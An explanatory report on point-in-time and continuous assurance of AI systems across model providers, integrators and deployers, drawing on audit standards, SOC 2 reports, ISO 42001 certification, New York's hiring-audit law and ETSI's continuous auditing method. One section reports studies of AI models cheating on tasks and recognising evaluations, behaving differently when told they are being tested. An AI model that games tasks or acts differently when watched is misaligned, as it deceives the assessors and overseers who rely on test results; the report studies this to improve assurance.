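# Continuous and point-in-time assurance of AI systems across organisational boundaries

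## What assurance is, who gives it and how long it lasts

Assurance gives people evidence-based grounds for relying on a claim that someone else makes about a system. The practice comes from accounting. Investors cannot go through a company's books themselves, so an auditor does it and tells them whether the published accounts are reliable. AI assurance does the same for claims about AI systems, such as the claim that a chatbot does not leak personal data, or that a model which sorts loan applications makes errors at the same rate for men and women.

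Most assurance is point-in-time, meaning it rests on evidence about a system at one date or over one closed period. In continuous assurance, somebody renews the evidence and the conclusions on a schedule and after changes, while the system is in use. The difference matters more for AI than for financial accounts, because an AI system may have changed since the auditor tested it, whereas last year's accounts stay as they were.

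Suppose a bank uses an AI assistant to handle customers' complaints. The assistant sorts each complaint by subject and urgency and drafts a reply, which an employee checks before it goes out. A software firm built the assistant on a language model that it did not train and pays another company to access. That company is the model provider, the organisation that trains or serves the underlying AI model. The software firm is the integrator, the organisation that builds a product on a model provider's model. The bank is the deployer, the organisation that uses the product in its own work and answers for the results.

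### Who gives assurance to whom

*ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (IAASB, 2013), the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's standard for assurance on matters other than past financial information, requires every engagement to involve at least three separate parties. The responsible party answers for what is being examined. The practitioner gathers evidence about it and reaches a conclusion. The intended users are the people the practitioner expects to rely on that conclusion.

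Suppose the software firm claims that its assistant passes every complaint mentioning fraud to a human. The firm is then the responsible party, an outside auditor could be the practitioner, and the bank is the user. But the bank will also make claims, perhaps to a regulator that wants to know whether customers get fair answers. The bank is the responsible party for that claim, and the regulator is the user. An organisation's role can therefore change from one claim to another.

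The responsible party may read the practitioner's report too, as long as it is not the only reader. The user can belong to the same organisation as the responsible party. IAASB gives the example of senior managers who hire a practitioner to examine work that a lower level of management runs. Assurance therefore requires the person who makes the claim to be separate from the person who has to rely on it. They can work for the same company, though in AI they very often work for different ones.

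A practitioner also needs criteria, meaning benchmarks to measure against, which many claims about AI lack. IAASB rules out "vague descriptions of expectations" and illustrates the problem with customer satisfaction. One assessor might count the complaints that a company resolved to the customer's acknowledged satisfaction, while another might count repeat purchases in the three months after the first purchase, and they may well get different answers about the same company. The claim "The assistant treats complainants fairly" has the same problem until someone specifies what to count.

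There are two levels of assurance. For *reasonable assurance*, the practitioner does enough work to state an opinion outright, such as that the company has complied. For *limited assurance*, the practitioner does less work and reports only that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest otherwise. A hurried reader can easily mistake limited assurance for reasonable assurance. Even reasonable assurance is not certainty, because practitioners test samples, controls have limits, and most of the available evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive.

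### Audit, certification and the words around them

People use several words, including *audit*, as if they all meant assurance. An audit is an examination of evidence against criteria, and it can serve many purposes. Some work that looks like an audit gives no assurance in the accountants' sense. In an agreed-upon-procedures engagement, for example, the practitioner runs tests agreed in advance with the client and reports the facts without drawing a conclusion. A security company does something similar when it attacks the bank's assistant for a week and gives the bank a list of the attacks that worked. The list may be very useful, but the bank still has to draw its own conclusion from it.

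*Conformity assessment* is the process of determining whether a system meets specified requirements, such as those of a law or a standard. In *AI Certification*, Kuch and Kirmes, of Germany's national accreditation body, distinguish three kinds of organisation that can do this: the system's supplier, an organisation with a user's interest in it, and an independent body. The EU's AI Act provides two routes for high-risk systems, a declaration by the provider and an assessment by an outside body. A company that says it carried out a conformity assessment may therefore have checked its own system.

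*Certification* is narrower, because only an independent body can grant it. A certificate may cover a product or a management system, which is the set of policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to run its affairs. The two are easy to confuse on a supplier's website. Kuch and Kirmes explain that a certificate for an AI management system shows that the organisation is competent to set up and run such a system. They still call these certificates the only "trust anchor" available for complex models, because they say there is no agreed standard way to measure properties such as robustness or bias. That is a reason to want good management around a model, but the certificate is still not evidence of what the model does. A bank with a certified supplier still has no test of its complaints assistant. Accreditation bodies oversee the certifiers and check that they are competent and impartial.

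An *attestation* is a signed statement by a person, a firm or a piece of hardware that something specified is true. Accountants also use the word in a second sense, which causes confusion. In an "attestation engagement", the practitioner checks someone else's measurements, whereas in a "direct engagement" the practitioner also does the measuring.

*Monitoring* is repeated measurement of a running system. If the software firm counts how often bank employees rewrite the assistant's drafts, it is monitoring. The count is good evidence, but it is not assurance until someone compares it with a criterion and gives the bank a conclusion.

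### How long a conclusion lasts

Three documents that AI companies already give their customers show how much the lifespan of assurance varies. Two are SOC 2 reports. SOC (System and Organization Controls) is a family of examinations run under the rules of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). AICPA's *System and Organization Controls* explains that these examinations exist to give users the information they need to assess the risks of outsourcing a service. They examine *controls*, which are measures meant to reduce a risk, such as a filter, an approval step or an access limit.

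A Type 1 report covers the design of controls on a single day. METR's *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2 Type 1)* (2025) is an example, from a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. The auditor concluded that the security controls on METR's testing platform were suitably designed as of August 1, 2025, but signed the report on December 16, so the evidence was four and a half months old before any customer could read it. The auditor also concluded that the design would do its job "if its controls operated effectively as of that date", but did not examine whether they did. The auditor warned against projecting the conclusion into the future, because conditions change and people grow lax about following procedures.

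According to *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), a Type 2 report also gives the auditor's opinion on whether the controls worked throughout a specified period, and lists the auditor's tests and their results. For example, one of METR's controls is a quarterly review of who has access to what. For a Type 1 report, the auditor assesses whether such a review would keep the wrong people out if staff carried it out properly. For a Type 2 report covering a year, the auditor can also look for records of the four reviews. Deloitte says that the period is usually six to twelve months and that companies mostly buy a Type 1 report only in their first year.

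ContractPod Technologies (2025), which sells AI software for managing contracts, has a SOC 2 Type 2 report for the period from October 1, 2023 to September 30, 2024. The report covers security, availability and confidentiality, but not processing integrity, which is the closest of the five SOC 2 categories to the question of whether a system produces correct output. A customer can learn a lot from such a report about who could access its contracts, but very little about whether the AI reads them correctly.

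Evidence covering a year is stronger than evidence covering a day, and harder to get, but it is still evidence about the past. The IAASB states that a practitioner's conclusion about a process ordinarily extends only to the end of the period examined and does not cover whether the process will keep working.

The third document is a certificate to ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, and it is meant to last three years. Certifiers have their own rules to follow. ISO (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006 in July 2025 to add AI-specific requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. India's accreditation board reprints the clauses of both in a checklist, NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), and the cycle goes like this:

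1. The certifier audits the organisation in two stages, first its documents and readiness, then whether it does what the documents describe. The three years start when the certifier decides to grant the certificate.
2. In each of the first two years the certifier carries out a surveillance audit, the first of them within twelve months of that decision.
3. In the third year, before the certificate expires, the certifier audits the whole management system again.

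A surveillance audit need not cover everything, but the auditor must check a list of items, including the organisation's internal audits, its handling of complaints, its fixes for earlier failings and any changes since the last visit. None of the listed items is a direct test of what a particular AI system produces, though the certifier must also adapt the audit programme to the risks of the client's AI systems.

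Surveillance audits are yearly, but they can be more than twelve months apart. European Accreditation's *Question 37.12 ISO 17021-1:2015, clause 9.1.3* (2019), an interpretation from the association of Europe's accreditation bodies, requires an audit in every calendar year and allows a slip from December into January only as an exception that the certifier has to justify. For a certificate granted in June 2026, surveillance audits in February 2027 and May 2028 would satisfy the rule, even though they are fifteen months apart.

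Some certifiers issued certificates that expired after one year, to make sure clients paid for the next audit and to stop them misusing a three-year certificate. European Accreditation's *Question 51.7 Certification Documents and Consistency with Recertification Cycle* (2026) rejected this practice. The certificate must show the three-year expiry date, although it may also state that its validity depends on the yearly audits.

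Under the clauses that NABCB reprints, a certified organisation must tell its certifier "without delay" about anything that may affect its ability to keep meeting the standard. The certifier may then audit at short notice instead of waiting for the next scheduled audit. The clauses give examples of what to report, including new owners, changes in key staff and major changes to the management system. The examples do not include a new version of a supplier's model, so the organisation has to judge whether such a change matters enough to report. The certifier must suspend the certificate of a client that refuses its surveillance audits.

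"Point-in-time" and "continuous" are two ends of a range. METR's report is at the point-in-time end. ContractPod's is slightly more continuous, and the ISO certificate more so, because its holder is checked every year and must report changes in between. Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026), in *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)*, argue for almost fully continuous assurance, in which software collects evidence from many tools, turns each item into a pass or a fail, and combines the results into a running signal of whether a system still deserves trust. The proposal has one worked case, which maps Australian government guardrails onto Microsoft's Copilot assistant, and the framework's high score comes from a benchmark its designers built.

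Where assurance falls on this range is separate from what it covers. The ISO certificate is renewed more regularly than either SOC report, but it covers how an organisation manages AI, which is only distant evidence of whether one complaint got the right reply. A bank comparing suppliers has to ask both how old the evidence can get before it is replaced and whether it bears on the claim the bank cares about.

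### Where continuous auditing came from

Continuous assurance is older than modern AI. By the late 1980s large companies kept their transactions in online databases, and an auditor who arrived once a year found errors long after they had happened. In 1989 the accounting researchers Michael Groomer and Uday Murthy proposed building audit modules into the database applications to capture suspicious transactions as they occurred. In 1991 Miklos Vasarhelyi and Fern Halper described a working system at AT&T Bell Laboratories that drew figures from the company's billing systems, compared them with expected values and raised an alarm when they diverged. Auditors have since used the approach on payments, payroll and access rights, and a specification from the European standards body ETSI now applies it to AI.

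Continuous auditing was never literally continuous. Some checks ran hourly and some monthly, depending on how fast the underlying business moved.

Management can run the same kind of software, but monitoring and auditing have different purposes. Managers monitor to find and fix problems, while auditors check whether management's claim is true, and that claim often includes "our monitoring works". If someone accidentally switches off a program that flags duplicate payments, the managers see no alerts and conclude that all is well. An auditor who enters a known duplicate finds out within minutes that the program isn't working. The certification rules protect this separation, and auditors' independence, by forbidding certifiers to carry out their clients' internal audits. According to NABCB, the ban still applies if the work is called an "inspection" or "assessment".

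### What the bank can see and what it cannot

In the AT&T case, the auditors and the billing systems belonged to one company, whereas the bank's complaints assistant belongs to three companies that each hold a different part of the evidence.

| | Can see | Can change | Must take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | How it trained the model; its own test results; the requests that reach its servers, as far as contracts allow | The model; the model's built-in safeguards; how long old versions stay available | What the assistant is for; what happens to the text after it leaves the servers |
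| Integrator (software firm) | Its own code and its instructions to the model; its test results; whatever usage records the bank shares | The instructions, filters and document search around the model; which version of the model it requests | That the model behind a version name is still the one it tested; that bank employees really check the drafts |
| Deployer (bank) | The complaints, the drafts and the employees' corrections; which customers come back dissatisfied | Which complaints go to the assistant; how closely employees check the drafts; whether to switch it off | How the model was made; the suppliers' test results; that the suppliers report their changes |

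The bank answers to customers and regulators for every letter, and it is the only one of the three that sees the outcomes, but the other two control most of what causes them. If the drafts become curt one Monday, the bank can see the change but can't tell whether the model provider altered the model, the software firm rewrote its instructions, or a different sort of complaint came in over the weekend.

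An audit report on the software firm would only partly help. The SOC 2 rules let a company's management either include a subcontractor's controls in the examination or carve them out. METR runs its platform on Amazon's cloud service and carved Amazon out. METR's description of its system therefore lists the types of control it assumes Amazon has, and the auditor did not examine any of them. METR's staff review Amazon's audit reports at least once a year. If the software firm carved out its model provider in the same way, the bank would receive a clean report that did not cover the model.

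## What one-time checks and checklists miss

Even if an auditor examined all three companies behind the complaints assistant and found nothing wrong, the result could still mislead the bank. The assistant may have changed since the examination. The auditor may have recorded that a control exists without finding out whether it works. Or the assistant, or the people who run it, may have behaved better during the examination than they do the rest of the year.

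Checking more often helps with these three failures to different degrees, though people often treat them as a single argument for it. Frequent checks help when a system keeps changing, and they help somewhat when behaviour improves under inspection. They do almost nothing about a control that exists only on paper, because ticking a box every month is no more informative than ticking it every year.

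### The system changes after the check

An AI product has many parts, and a change in any of them can change what the product does. The complaints assistant could change by at least six routes:

| What changes | Example | Who causes it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The provider puts an updated model behind the same name | Model provider |
| Prompt (the standing instructions to the model) | The software firm asks for shorter replies, and the drafts stop mentioning the right to appeal | Integrator |
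| Data | Somebody adds the new fee schedule to the document search and leaves the old one in | Integrator or deployer |
| Tools (other software the model can operate) | The assistant gains access to account balances, and with it a new way to disclose them | Integrator |
| Users | Employees who used to correct every draft start approving them unread | Deployer |
| Surroundings | A card network fails, and thousands of complaints arrive of a kind the tests hardly covered | Nobody at the three companies |

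In the last two cases nobody has changed the software, so a change log would be empty. The general term is *drift*, a change over time in a system's inputs, behaviour or performance, whether or not anyone altered the system.

A new version of a model can behave quite differently from the one before. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment, described as "very tentative", that gave two successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable a task with a chance to cheat. Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% of runs and Fable 5.2 in 34%. If a supplier had switched to Fable 5.2, an audit of Fable 5.1 on this task would have overstated the cheating rate for its customers by 23 percentage points. The experiment used only one task, so the size of the difference is weak evidence about other uses.

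Organisations that rely on AI could watch for such changes, but evidence from Australia suggests that few do, even among large and closely supervised firms. In late 2025, the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises banks, insurers and pension funds, examined a selected group of the largest ones. APRA (2026) reported in a letter to the industry the following April that all of them were adopting AI, and that many were testing or introducing it for tasks such as processing loan applications, sorting insurance claims and dealing with customers.

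APRA found that firms relied on point-in-time and sample-based methods, which it considered "ill suited" to models that "learn, adapt and degrade over time". Few had continuous validation or monitoring that would promptly detect drift, bias or a failed control. Many internal audit and risk teams lacked the specialist skills and tools to assess AI, particularly where it acted as an agent, made decisions automatically or helped to write code. Assurance often lagged behind deployment, so firms were using systems that their own auditors had not yet examined.

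APRA partly blamed a habit of treating AI as "just another technology". The firms' existing procedures for managing software changes were often fragmented, their controls over AI systems after launch were weak, and their contracts with suppliers seldom covered model updates.

APRA did not publish how many firms it examined or how many it meant by "few", and its letter did not describe any case in which an unnoticed change harmed a customer. The letter does establish that these firms would probably be slow to notice such a change, and a regulator's examination is better evidence of that than a survey in which firms describe themselves.

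APRA's phrase about models that learn and adapt also needs some care, because most language models that companies rent do not learn from their customers between versions. A system that uses one can still change before the supplier announces an update. The model is only one of the six routes to change in the table, and the bank's own employees are responsible for at least one of the others.

### The checklist records a control that may not work

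Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the audit on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. Several groups have studied the law's results.

The main figure in each audit is the *impact ratio*, which is a group's selection rate (the share of its members the tool selects) divided by the highest selection rate of any group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the impact ratio for women is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb used by US federal agencies, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse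 impact on a group.

Local Law 144 does not require any particular ratio. An employer whose tool selects women at half the rate of men complies with this law once it has published that fact, though it may be violating others. The compliance checklist item "bias audit completed in the past twelve months" is met whatever the audit found.

Few employers have visibly completed even the checklist. For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers in autumn 2023, looking for the required audit reports and notices to candidates. They were trained to search as a keen job applicant might, and spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers then checked the students' findings and asked employers to correct any errors in them. Of the 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit report and 13 had posted a notice. Among the 267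 that were advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit report and 12 had posted a notice.

About 95% of the employers had no audit report that the students could find, but the study cannot show how many of them were breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if its output is the sole basis for a decision, outweighs every other criterion or overrules other conclusions, including human ones. Employers judge for themselves whether their tools meet this test, and two companies with identical software can reach different answers. A missing report may therefore mean that the employer has no such tool, considers its tool exempt, is still looking for an auditor, or has an audit and is keeping it private. The students may also have missed some documents. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply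 but not those that don't. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. The sample also leaned towards companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so other parts of the job market may differ.

The New York State Comptroller later audited how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025 (DCI Consulting, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). The comptroller published the findings in December 2025. Among the 32 companies covered, the department had found one problem and the state auditors found 17 potential ones, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) adds that the auditors called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised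 both the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the department's compliance reviews. The comptroller's own summary, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, noted that the department had particular trouble when employers disclosed neither their use of AI nor an audit.

The department's own controls therefore had the same weakness as the employers' audits. An assessor with a checklist could have ticked both its complaints procedure and its compliance reviews. But applicants can complain only if they know that a tool has screened them, and an employer that posts nothing does not tell them. Wright and colleagues knew of no complaints when they published their study.

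These are problems of non-compliance and enforcement. The audits that employers did publish also have faults, which would remain even if every employer in the city obeyed the law. Gerchick and colleagues found several such faults after collecting every audit they could find up to early November 2024, 116 in total.

The most serious problem is missing data, because many applicants do not state their race or sex. Suppose a tool selects 250 of 500 men and 210 of 500 women. The selection rates are 0.50 and 0.42, so the impact ratio is 0.84, which is above the 0.8 threshold. Suppose the tool also selected 40 of another 200 applicants who did not state their sex. If they were all women, the true rate for women would be 250 out of 700, or about 0.36, and the ratio would fall to 0.71. Without knowing the sex of those applicants, nobody can tell whether the tool's true ratio is above or below 0.8.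 Gerchick and colleagues found that most audits reported no ratios below 0.8, but that many of the tools could fall below it if the missing applicants were counted.

Some audits also did not measure the tool's effect in real use. Under the law, audits of tools that score candidates count who scores above the median. An employer that interviews only the top 5% could therefore publish a good ratio at the median even if hardly any women reached the interview. Other audits used test data in questionable ways or combined data from several employers without explaining how, so a company's posted audit might reveal little about its own hiring. Some employers and auditors posted each new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier results and made it hard to see whether a tool was getting better or worse.

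Non-compliance can also distort the published results. In the reports that Wright and colleagues collected, only 9 of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that line. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then did not post it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, although it may have stopped using the tool. The law sets no minimum ratio, but a low one could help someone suing the employer, so a company with a bad result has a good reason not to publish it.

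More frequent audits would solve none of this. An employer that fails to post yearly results can also fail to post monthly ones, and a ratio that leaves out a sixth of the applicants is just as incomplete in a monthly report. The bank should ask what happened when somebody tested a control. A supplier's statement that "a filter sends complaints about fraud to a human" establishes only that the filter exists. To find out whether it works, someone could feed in fifty differently worded complaints about fraud and count how many reach a human.

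### Behaviour changes under inspection

A measurement can be accurate and still mislead if the subject knows when it will happen. Air pollution monitoring in the United States is a clear example. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits particulates, the tiny particles in smoke and exhaust, and counties that exceed the limits face costly restrictions. To save money, many monitoring sites measure only one day in six, and the EPA publishes the schedule in advance. Hardly anything else in weather or business follows a six-day cycle, so if the air is cleaner on measuring days, the schedule is very likely the reason.

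*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite readings to compare air pollution on days when ground monitors were on and days when they were off. The data covered 1,193 sites in 563 counties from 2001 to 2013. Pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days, a gap about the size of the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. The gap exceeded 7% when the previous month's pollution had been above the annual limit, which put the county at risk of failing, and it disappeared when pollution was far below the limit.

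Several comparisons support this reading. Zou found no gap around sites that measure every day, and none around monitors that follow the same calendar but measure other pollutants with no legal limit. At 490 sites that stopped measuring, the gap had averaged about 2.1% and then closed. Pollution rose on what had been the measuring days and hardly changed on the others, which suggests that the unmeasured days had shown the normal level.

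Zou could not identify everyone who cut emissions on measuring days, but local governments seem to have played a part. They sometimes issue public warnings that ask residents to drive less and save energy, and they were about 10% more likely to issue one on a measuring day.

More frequent measurement helped. At sites that measured one day in three, the gap was under 0.3% and not statistically significant, although Zou found a response at sites far from any daily monitor. Even a continuous schedule doesn't fully solve the problem. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou found 14 metropolitan areas with clusters of monitors whose shutdowns suspiciously coincided with pollution alerts.

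An obvious answer is to inspect without notice, as American hospital inspections already do. The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, makes an unannounced visit to each one every 18 to 36 months. Staff still know once the inspectors have arrived, and the inspection lasts about a week. As AcademyHealth explains, a hospital that loses its accreditation may suffer in reputation or even close.

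*Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared patients who happened to be admitted during an unannounced inspection week with patients admitted in the three weeks before or after. It covered 1,984 hospitals from 2008 to 2012 and about 1.7 million admissions of patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly serves older Americans. Of those admitted during inspections, 7.03% died within 30 days, against 7.21% of the others. Adjusted for differences between the patients, the gap was 0.12 percentage points, or roughly one fewer death per 830 admissions. In major teaching hospitals, mortality was 5.93% during inspections and 6.41% in the other weeks.

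The overall effect is small and imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.01 to 0.22 points. But when the researchers randomly shuffled the inspection dates a thousand times, the real drop was larger than 99.5% of the changes in the shuffled data. They could not tell what the staff had done differently. Length of stay did not change significantly, nor did infections or the other safety measures they examined.

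The inspections seem to have done patients some good, but they were a poor guide to care in an ordinary week. An inspector who accurately records what happens during a visit will tend to overrate the care that patients get the rest of the time. The same problem applies to the bank's assistant, because employees who know that an auditor is watching will probably read the drafts more carefully than usual.

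### Models that recognise tests

AI models can also behave differently under test, even without a motive like that of a county, which has something to lose if it fails. This happens whenever a test looks different from ordinary use and the model's output depends on the difference.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before their release. Its report *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on December 2, describes how several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. The technical paper behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some of them are weakening faster than the institute had anticipated. Part of the problem is that models can recognise tests. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated,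 according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news account of the AISI report.

*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports a research laboratory's finding that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of evaluations to nearly the level of American models within a few months. An assessor may therefore learn less about this year's model from tests that worked well on last year's.

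The 96% figure is the share of runs in which the model's output raised the possibility of a test, not the share in which the model acted on it. A model that also raised this possibility in 96% of ordinary conversations might behave the same way in tests and in real use. Checking whether a test result carries over to real use requires comparing behaviour in the two settings, and two recent comparisons gave opposing results.

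In the experiment with the two versions of Claude Fable, peralice ran the same task again with one added line, which said that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Fable 5.1's cheating rate hardly changed, going from 57% of runs to 53%, but Fable 5.2's fell from 34% to 7%. An assessor who tested the newer model only with that line would have reported about a fifth of the cheating rate it showed without the line. However, the experiment covered a single task and was a couple of days' work, and the post's author has since retreated from its original title, which called the model paranoid.

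The other comparison comes from OpenAI. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) examines long tasks in which an AI agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and must decide how to respond. All six models studied did worse in the safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model what the evaluation was for had a large effect, with correct and incorrect descriptions moving the results in opposite directions, but telling it only that it was under evaluation made no significant difference. The gap between tests and real use was widest for the models that most often expressed a wrong idea of what the test was about.

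The OpenAI study, the broader of the two, counts against the idea that models simply behave well when tested and badly afterwards, but it does not make test results more reliable. Assessors of the hospitals and counties know that inspection makes performance look better than it usually is, so they can discount the results a little. There is no standard correction for AI models, because the error may go either way and may change with the next version.

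The remaining step is to compare test results directly with real use, as OpenAI has started to do. The bank could compare the assistant's performance on a sample of last month's complaints with its performance on the supplier's test set. A large gap in either direction would mean that the test results do not reflect performance in real use. A check done only before release cannot include this comparison, because there is no real use yet.

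### What one-time checks do well

APRA based its criticism of point-in-time assurance on a single in-depth review of a group of firms, itself a point-in-time exercise, which found problems that the firms' own routines had apparently not prompted them to fix. In New York, a single outside audit found 17 potential violations where the department responsible for enforcement had found one. Occasional, laborious examinations like these find problems that standing processes miss, which is an argument against assurance that consists entirely of automatic measurements.

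An examiner can ask questions that nobody thought to turn into a metric. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) presents an assessment based largely on interviews. The assessor first works out who is responsible for what at each stage of a system's life, then interviews each of those people using prepared questions. The assessor also examines the data, models and test results, grades the system against a table of good practice, and recommends improvements in a report.

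The researchers who designed the assessment tried it on a tool that labels business documents at a large private company and on one that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance. In both cases they found problems specific to that system. Interviews are well suited to finding such problems. If a software firm and a bank each believe that the other tests each new version, every automatic measurement may look fine, but a conversation with each would expose the gap. The evidence is still thin, because the researchers ran both trials themselves and their only other evidence was six interviews with experts. They also intend the assessment for use at several points in a system's life, not as a single check.

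Another strength of a check before release is that it can stop a fault from reaching anyone, whereas monitoring finds the fault after it has started to affect people. If the assistant sometimes puts one customer's account details into a letter to another, the bank will want to know before the first letter goes out. APRA therefore expects firms to assess risk and security thoroughly before deployment as well as throughout a system's life.

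Periodic inspection may also lead to improvements that last longer than a week. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a systematic review, covered 24 studies of accreditation and patients' outcomes. Fifteen found a positive effect, five did not, and none found overall harm. Several of the studies compared hospitals that met the standards with hospitals that largely did not, so some of the apparent benefit may only reflect that well-run hospitals are better at passing inspections and at keeping patients alive. The favourable findings on mortality also came from just two accreditation schemes, one American and one Danish.

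Daily monitoring also costs more. In the EPA's 1993 figures, which Zou cites, a particulate monitor cost about $21,000 a year to run one day in six and $41,000 to run every day. Six times as many measurements for about twice the money is a good bargain for a county close to the legal limit, but the extra measurements add very little in a county with clean air, because Zou found no difference there between measured and unmeasured days.

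The same reasoning applies to AI systems. A tool that sorts incoming post by department, running on the bank's own computers with a fixed model and fixed instructions, can change in few ways and does little damage when it makes a mistake. It may need only a thorough check at the start and another when something changes. The complaints assistant, however, depends on two outside companies, either of which can alter it on any working day, and its mistakes reach customers in letters from the bank.

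## Turning requirements into repeated measurements

Before anyone can check every week that the complaints assistant "protects customers' privacy", somebody must decide what to count, where and how often to count it, and how high the count may go before the assistant fails. *Operationalisation* is this translation of a requirement into a metric, a threshold and a measurement procedure that a machine can run. New York City defined a metric for employers, the impact ratio, but set no threshold. The EU's AI Act requires "appropriate levels" of accuracy and robustness but specifies neither a metric nor a number.

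ETSI's technical specification TS 104 008, *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026), describes how to turn requirements into measurements and repeat those measurements for as long as the system is in use. ETSI, one of the EU's three official standards organisations, calls the method CABCA.

ETSI acknowledges that the AI Act does not require anyone to use CABCA, and offers the method as one way to meet the Act's duties, such as monitoring a high-risk system after it goes on the market. *Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) points out that the specification is also not a *harmonised standard*. Following CABCA therefore does not let a company claim the legal presumption of compliance that a harmonised standard provides for the parts of the Act it covers.

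The Act requires an assessment before a high-risk system goes on the market and another after a "substantial modification". *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) says the Act does not state how much confidence such an assessment must provide. According to *Who judges the judges?* (Dussert, 2026), lawmakers have postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, so companies still have some time to choose a method.

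### The six steps

ETSI divides the work between an *auditee*, usually the company that provides the AI system, and an *auditing party*, which judges whether the system conforms. For the complaints assistant, the auditee would normally be the software firm. The steps are:

| Step | What happens | Output | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping | The auditee collects the laws, standards, contracts and policies that apply to the system | Conformity specification | Auditee; an outside auditor, if there is one, verifies or accepts it |
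| Operationalisation | The auditee turns those requirements into metrics, thresholds and measurement procedures | Operationalisation specification | Auditee; stakeholders approve it, and an outside auditor verifies or accepts it |
| Evidence gathering | Software takes measurements from logs, data samples, model files and other records | Measurement results | Auditee |
| Automated analysis | Software compares the results with the thresholds | List of findings, including any failures | Auditee |
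| Status reporting | Software combines the findings into a report and updates the system's status | Assessment report, with the evidence behind it | Auditee produces it; auditing party reviews it |
| Follow-up | The auditee fixes failures, and the next round of measurement tests the fix | Corrective action and, if necessary, a new round | Auditee |

Requirements from different sources can conflict, so ETSI ranks them. Binding law comes first, then harmonised standards, then industry practice and internal policy. If the bank's internal policy requires the software firm to keep every log for ten years but data protection law forbids it, the law takes precedence.

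Operationalisation takes the most judgement. The firm starts with broad qualities such as privacy or accuracy, identifies the risks to each, writes a requirement that addresses each risk, and gives each requirement at least one metric. It must also state how often to check each requirement and justify each threshold by the system's intended use. Finally, it must identify the known sources of uncertainty in each measurement, including any from AI inside the measuring tool.

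The resulting document is also a configuration file from which the assessment software reads its metrics and thresholds, so the audit applies exactly the rules that people approved. The document can also include a supplier's results. For example, the software firm could configure its file to query the model provider's conformity status, if the provider made one available.

CABCA differs most from an ordinary audit in its follow-up. An auditor who finds a fault normally comes back, or asks for proof, to verify the repair. Under CABCA, the next round of measurements checks the repair instead. This is faster, but a repair counts as successful once the metric is back within its limit, even if the underlying problem remains.

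An organisation has to meet four groups of prerequisites before it starts:

- **Knowledge:** it understands the rules that apply to its system, the system's risk class under those rules, and the results of earlier assessments. Its staff have AI training suited to their roles.
- **Expertise:** it has people who understand the system technically and people who can turn a legal requirement into a metric.
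- **Infrastructure:** it can collect, process and analyse evidence automatically and reliably.
- **Risk management:** it knows who has an interest in the system, and each system has a named owner with the authority to spend money on a risk or accept it.

Small suppliers may find this hard. They have nothing to measure if they have never kept the assistant's drafts, and they will struggle to write the specification if their only lawyer has never met their engineers.

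### Approving the method and reviewing the results

In ETSI's approach, stakeholders approve the operationalisation specification at the start and again whenever the system, its data or the requirements change significantly. They review the assessment reports often, because the software produces a new one in every round.

Most of the important decisions come up in the first approval. A bank employee who reads "0.3%, limit 0.5%, pass" each month can't tell from the report whether 0.5% is a sensible limit or whether the software searches the right files. The bank should read the specification before the first report arrives. It may have to request a copy, because under ETSI's list of who receives which documents, the organisation that operates a system gets only "monitoring dashboards and alerts". The provider has all the documents, and a certifier gets the test protocols, results and logs.

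What happens to a report depends on which of three paths the provider chooses:

- **Self-assessment:** the provider reviews its own report and records its own conformity status.
- **Third-party assessment:** the provider gives an independent body the report and the evidence, and that body decides whether the system conforms. The two organisations' computers can exchange the data automatically.
- **Certification:** an accredited certification body audits the report from either of the other paths, together with the evidence, and issues, refuses or revokes a certificate.

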